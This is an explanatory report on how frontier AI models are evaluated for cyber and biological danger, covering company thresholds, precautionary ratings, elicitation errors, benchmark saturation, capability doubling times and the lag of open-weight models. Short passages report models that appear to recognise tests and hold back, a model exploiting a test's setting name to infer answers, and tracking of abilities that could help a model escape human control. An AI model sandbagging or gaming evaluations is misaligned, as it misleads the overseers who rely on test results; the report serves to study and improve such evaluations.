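Two companies could therefore use the same result to give a model different ratings without either making a mistake. The British institute's Zero Energy range tests Meta's threshold almost directly, although Meta's example is a fully updated network and Zero Energy lacked the latest updates. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, evaluators would also have to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do. Anthropic's threshold depends on the word "significantly", which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges has no agreed meaning in these policies.

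OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 and both GPT-6.2 models Critical in November. It based the GPT-6 Astra rating on four public benchmarks, two of its own, expert-led tests on hardened browsers and operating systems, and Irregular's results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the rating assumes "the right tools and access", so it doesn't mean that every user can mount an attack at that level.

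The companies' cyber policies mostly concern unskilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum found that they generally lack thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, though such groups may be able to do the most harm. The policies also don't specify how to compare a small gain for thousands of novices with a large gain for one group. Anthropic has gone further in another domain by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

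### When a company cannot rule out danger

A company can wait for evidence that a model has a dangerous ability before adding safeguards, or it can add them unless evidence shows that the model lacks it. In 2025 Anthropic took the second, more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require stricter protections, so it released the model with those protections in place. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary, and accepts that laboratory trials might eventually overturn it.

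A company's rule for when to add safeguards can matter as much as the test results. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model could seriously help a novice. A company that adds safeguards only when the chance is at least 90% would not add them, but one that leaves them out only when the chance is below 5% would.

This caution has become more important as models have improved. It is reassuring when a model fails an easy exam, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model could help someone carry out a dangerous task. A laboratory trial to answer that question usually takes too long to finish before the model is released.

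The clearest recent case was in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, the model would have been less protected during those weeks.

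No evidence has yet confirmed the precautionary ratings in biology. Such ratings can lead to filters that stop novices but also obstruct legitimate scientists. They may be hard to remove, because a trial showing that one model lacks a dangerous ability does not show that newer models released before the trial ends lack it too. They also make a company's labels harder to compare across domains. For example, OpenAI's High rating in biology means it could not rule out that a model had the relevant ability, while its Critical rating in cybersecurity means it believes the model does.

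### The two public syntheses

Two broader reviews combine evidence without deciding whether to release a particular model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers domains the institute considers critical to national security and public safety, including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, safeguards, effects on society, and abilities that could help a model escape human control. It draws mainly on the institute's tests of more than 30 models over two years, and describes trends without ranking models or companies.

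The institute normally ran each task ten times per model and shows error bars on some of its charts. It warns that the results are not a forecast and may generally underestimate the most that models can do. Like the institute's time horizons, repeated runs do not show how a model would do on other tasks.

Many of the charts also show the best score so far, a line that can never fall. If a company released five equally good models, one would probably set a new record by luck, so small rises in these lines are weak evidence that models have improved. Luck cannot explain the largest changes. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, for example, success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

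The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research by many organisations and reports no tests of its own. It covers malfunctions and wider effects on society as well as deliberate misuse. It expresses uncertainty mostly in words, describing where evidence is thin or where researchers disagree, such as on whether AI mainly helps experts or novices. A review like this is less exposed to one tester's mistakes, but it cannot fill gaps in the published research and has to compare studies that used different models, tasks and human baselines.

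### What makes a model look weaker or stronger

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute compared models on a software engineering benchmark with and without the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and divide a task into parts. In late 2024, this scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because further training, longer attempts or different tools might reveal more capability.

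Refusals, as in the biology exams, make scores too low if evaluators count them as wrong answers and can make scores too high if evaluators count them as right. Some models also show signs of recognising a test, and if they hold back as a result, their scores will be too low.

A human baseline from only a few people can be too low or too high, which makes a model look better or worse than it should. On one of OpenAI's troubleshooting exams, the threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, which is close to the third-highest score. If the 12 were a random sample of qualified scientists, the third-highest score could easily fall anywhere between the 52nd and 95th percentiles of all such scientists. With 36 people, as in the virology exam, the equivalent range is still roughly the 64th to the 90th percentile.

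Familiar test material raises scores. In one ExploitBench task, which comes from the set of known browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but remembered another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI also tested the model on flaws disclosed after the end of its training data. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, so memory does not explain all of its improvement.

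A test can also have unexpected faults. OpenAI has retired a biology test in which a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that only one would, but some early versions worked this out from the name of a software setting. The final version of GPT-6 Astra scored zero. Picking one protein at random each time should score about 20%, so the zero may reflect how the model approached the questions more than what it knew about proteins.

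Errors that lower scores matter most when a company uses a low score to rule out danger. OpenAI reduced this problem in its tests for Critical capability in biology by including a version of the model that does not refuse. But weak elicitation or a flawed test could still have made that version score too low.

### Reporting the reasoning as well as the scores

Outsiders often cannot check how a company got from its results to its conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* argues that many companies report too little about how they ran their tests and how the results informed their judgements. For example, a company may report that a model scored above the human average without explaining how expert those humans were. Some companies have published results only for models with safeguards already in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed those safeguards.

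The standard's checklist covers six subjects: the threat, the design and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. The questions on interpretation address the missing reasoning most directly. To answer them, the company has to connect its evidence to its conclusion, and state what results would have proved that conclusion wrong and whether it recorded this in advance. Without an advance commitment, a company could always respond to an alarming score by deciding that the test was poor. The questions also cover how the company expects models to perform in the near future and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

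OpenAI's recent reports answer some of these questions. The GPT-6 Astra report explains which obstacles the biology tests represent and what kind of evidence might change the High rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests that informed its ratings separately from those included only for information.

*STREAM* also asks how long a company had to interpret its results before release. Part of that timeline is public for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and completed its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. This gave SecureBio enough time to find a problem and help correct it. With its outer filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test on evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

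Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a sample question or a model's answer could help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea that few people had considered. *STREAM* recommends that companies remove such details from the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would provide a statement for publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers redactions and external review of the company's risk reports.

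This arrangement works only if the outside body has enough access and independence to disagree with the company. *STREAM* cites Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as an example of how companies can mislead the public about safety. *STREAM* itself assesses the quality of a report, not of the tests, so a company could describe a weak test clearly and still meet the standard.

### Domains with few public results

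Some dangerous domains have hardly any published tests. OpenAI uses biology results to rate chemistry as well, so a model could become much better at chemistry without any change in the scores behind its rating. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 focuses on biological threats. The UK AI Security Institute tests chemistry, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not list radiological or nuclear weapons among its domains.

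For nuclear weapons, the main reassurance comes from physical obstacles. CSIS points out that a model cannot supply enriched uranium, specialised facilities or the authority of a state. This argument is strong for individuals but much weaker for governments. CSIS cites researchers David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. In theory, it could also help them hide some of the work. A test of whether a model helps novices would not detect either effect.

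The argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and do not require enriched uranium. Chemical weapons also need physical materials and practical skill, but the few published results are too limited to show how much of the remaining work a model could make easier.

A lack of published results is not evidence of safety, because a company may not have run a test, or a government may have run one and kept the results secret. CSIS recommends that American agencies, including the Department of Energy, work with national laboratories and independent experts to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

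## How quickly the findings go out of date

Each published result describes particular models on a particular date. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). Several groups have tried to measure how quickly this happens.

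### Doubling times

AISI tracks progress in hacking by the time horizon, or how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d),

where h₀ is the horizon at the start. In November 2025 AISI estimated that d was 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when companies introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. Two models that AISI reported on afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

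Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

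Projections based on these rates diverge quickly. The table applies each rate to 16 minutes, AISI's estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 16 minutes becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 45 minutes |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 69 minutes |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 94 minutes |
| METR's software tasks, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 116 minutes |
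| METR's software tasks, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 128 minutes |

After two years, the November rate gives just over two hours and the February rate about nine. A government that planned around the November estimate would prepare for much weaker models than one that used the February estimate.

All of these estimates depend on a few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, its February estimate of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. At those rates, 16 minutes would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes after a year. The starting date matters even more. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months when it counted from 2019.

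The estimates are also limited because they come mostly from self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do worse on messier work. Some of METR's software tasks involve cybersecurity, so its results are only a partly independent check on AISI's. The figures are good evidence that models have improved quickly at well-defined computer work, but they do not show that the danger from hacking doubles at the same rate.

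### Models that are too good for the test

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trends, but AISI doesn't know by how much because both models solved nearly all of its six longest tasks on every attempt. Those tasks take experts eight to 12 hours.

Suppose one model solves 80% of 12-hour tasks and another solves 95%. If success falls gradually as tasks get longer (b = 1 in the formula for time horizons), their 80% horizons are 12 hours and 57 hours. At the February rate, that gap is more than ten months of progress. Yet the weaker model would solve six out of six 12-hour tasks about a quarter of the time. AISI therefore can't tell whether the two models represent a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

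METR has the same problem. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 it introduced a larger set with more long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

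Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, so changing the test did not create a false trend in this case.

Harder tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy range, and at the February rate, models would double their time horizon in slightly less time. A range designed to be just beyond the best current models may therefore be within reach of new models by the time it is ready. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

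### Which questions still tell models apart

A test is saturated when models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish them. It can also be partly saturated, when every leading model gets many of the questions right but a few questions still separate them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in biology in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study published in August.

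They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that only strong models answer correctly is probably hard, and a model that answers hard questions correctly is probably strong. A computer adjusts both sets of estimates until they fit the results as well as possible. In a common version of the method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

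P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability increases. The table shows two invented models with abilities of 3 and 4, when a is 1.

| Difficulty of the question | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 3.5 (close to the models' ability) | 38% | 62% | 24 |
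| 8 (far too hard) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

Only questions of medium difficulty separate models well. An evaluator would need about nine times as many easy questions to tell models apart as reliably. As models improve, the useful questions become easy, and questions that were far too hard become useful.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative about the leading models, but a set of difficult ones still is. Recent gains have been largest on difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. An average over the whole test can hide such gains. If every model correctly answers the same 80 of 100 questions, and a new model raises the score on the other 20 from 4 to 12, the score on those 20 triples but the total rises only from 84 to 92.

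The link to real-world risk is still a theory. A difficult question may concern an obstacle that would stop a real attacker, or it may just be obscure.

Hacking tests show how quickly benchmarks can saturate. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. The leading closed models recorded their first successes a few months later, and Mythos 5 has since completed more than a third of its runs. CyScenarioBench is not yet saturated, but ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws, is. In July 2026, the best American models managed to run their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in September.

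Evaluators can respond by replacing the questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, and that GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. The score may have fallen partly because the model was less familiar with the new flaws, since it remembered at least one published flaw. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, the rebuilt test can again measure improvement, at least until a later model learns about those flaws in training.

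Another option is to use a much harder test. On Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This difference barely showed on Irregular's short tests of network attacks, because both models scored near the maximum.

### Later versions, larger budgets and lower prices

A result can go out of date even without a new model family. For instance, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range, which the first checkpoint had never done.

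Letting the same model use more tokens can have an even larger effect. When Lyptus Research raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens per task, the model's 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the 5.7-month doubling rate, models would need about ten months to improve that much.

This also affects the doubling times. The newest models benefit most from larger budgets, so AISI's fixed limit may hide part of their advantage and make progress look slower than it is. Researchers at Lyptus also think their own estimate of the rate of progress is too low.

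Lower prices make larger budgets affordable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares the cost of two open-weight models with that of older closed models of similar ability on short hacking tasks. The figures use the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
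|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on about 45 tasks for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Low prices make unreliable models more useful to anyone who can keep trying. A full attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt covers 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts.

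Extra attempts don't help if a model always gets stuck at the same point. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it matched the stronger Opus 4.5 on short tasks. So a saving on short tasks may not carry over to a whole attack.

Findings about what a model cannot do go out of date fastest, since a new checkpoint, a larger budget or a better tool can overturn them. A success is more durable evidence of what that model can do, though it may be less relevant to real targets once their owners have fixed the weaknesses the model exploited.

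### The delay in trials with people

Automated tests can barely keep up with new models. METR runs its agents about 1,000 times to measure one model's time horizon. In theory this takes about a day, but faults in the tasks, checks for cheating and human review usually stretch it to at least one or two weeks. METR has limited staff and skips some models. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

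Trials with people take much longer. Participants in the Active Site laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and finished in late August 2025. The results appeared about six months later, in February 2026. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis of the transcripts in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session. They found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

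More frequent trials would reduce this problem but not remove it. If researchers finished a trial every six months and published each one six months later, the latest published result would always describe models in use six to 12 months earlier.

The hacking rates don't measure how much laboratory advice improved during that time. Progress on biology exams has been slower recently, so a year-old biology trial may be less outdated than a year-old hacking test. But small changes in advice can matter a great deal when a single wrong choice ruins an experiment, so exam scores may not reflect how much more useful a model has become.

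In human trials, the measured benefit of a model goes out of date much sooner than the number of novices who succeed with only the internet. That number does not depend on the latest model, provided that researchers can still keep AI out of the control group.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the closed model that performs most like a new open-weight one, then comparing their release dates. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap in hacking ability was 6 to 10 months. By July 2026 it had fallen to between 4 and 7 months. Lyptus Research independently estimated 5.7 months.

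| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | almost 7 months |

The short tasks provide stronger evidence because there were 70 of them, whereas AISI had only a few ranges, but only eight of the 70 were at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The estimate is based on past results, and AISI warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

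Soon afterward, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the company published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

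| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws exploited to run code (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps, close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, suggests a longer gap of about five months. The estimates differ because a single success shows what a model can occasionally do, while the average also reflects how often it gets stuck. Irregular similarly found that the best closed models' main advantage was reliability over long attacks, not basic knowledge of cybersecurity.

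Moonshot's next model has caught up further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a gap of about four months, or five until anyone could download the model. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", while open-weight models had become more capable.

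According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model might have scored higher without the cut. If AISI tested the version with less hacking data, the result suggests that general skill at programming and long tasks can make up for much of the data a developer removes.

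### How much time safeguards buy

Safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability from becoming widely available only until an equally capable open-weight model is released.

If Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the new ranges carry over to real software, the organisations that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about seven months to fix flaws before anyone could download a model of at least comparable ability. Others had less time because they had to wait for fixes or for access to a similar closed model.

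OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in September. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027, which fits the NCSC's forecast of 2027. If the gap is 6 to 10 months, one could match it between March and July instead. That difference could affect whether an organisation that needs half a year to replace old systems finishes in time.

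fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* points out that the NCSC's advice to organisations contains nothing new, but the agency wants them to act on it faster.

These dates apply only to hacking. The best open-weight model scored almost as high on the text-only part of SecureBio's virology exam as GPT-6 Astra did on the whole exam. Safeguards on the leading closed models may therefore delay access to written biology knowledge only briefly. They may still matter for abilities that the exam does not measure, such as helping someone through a long series of failed experiments.
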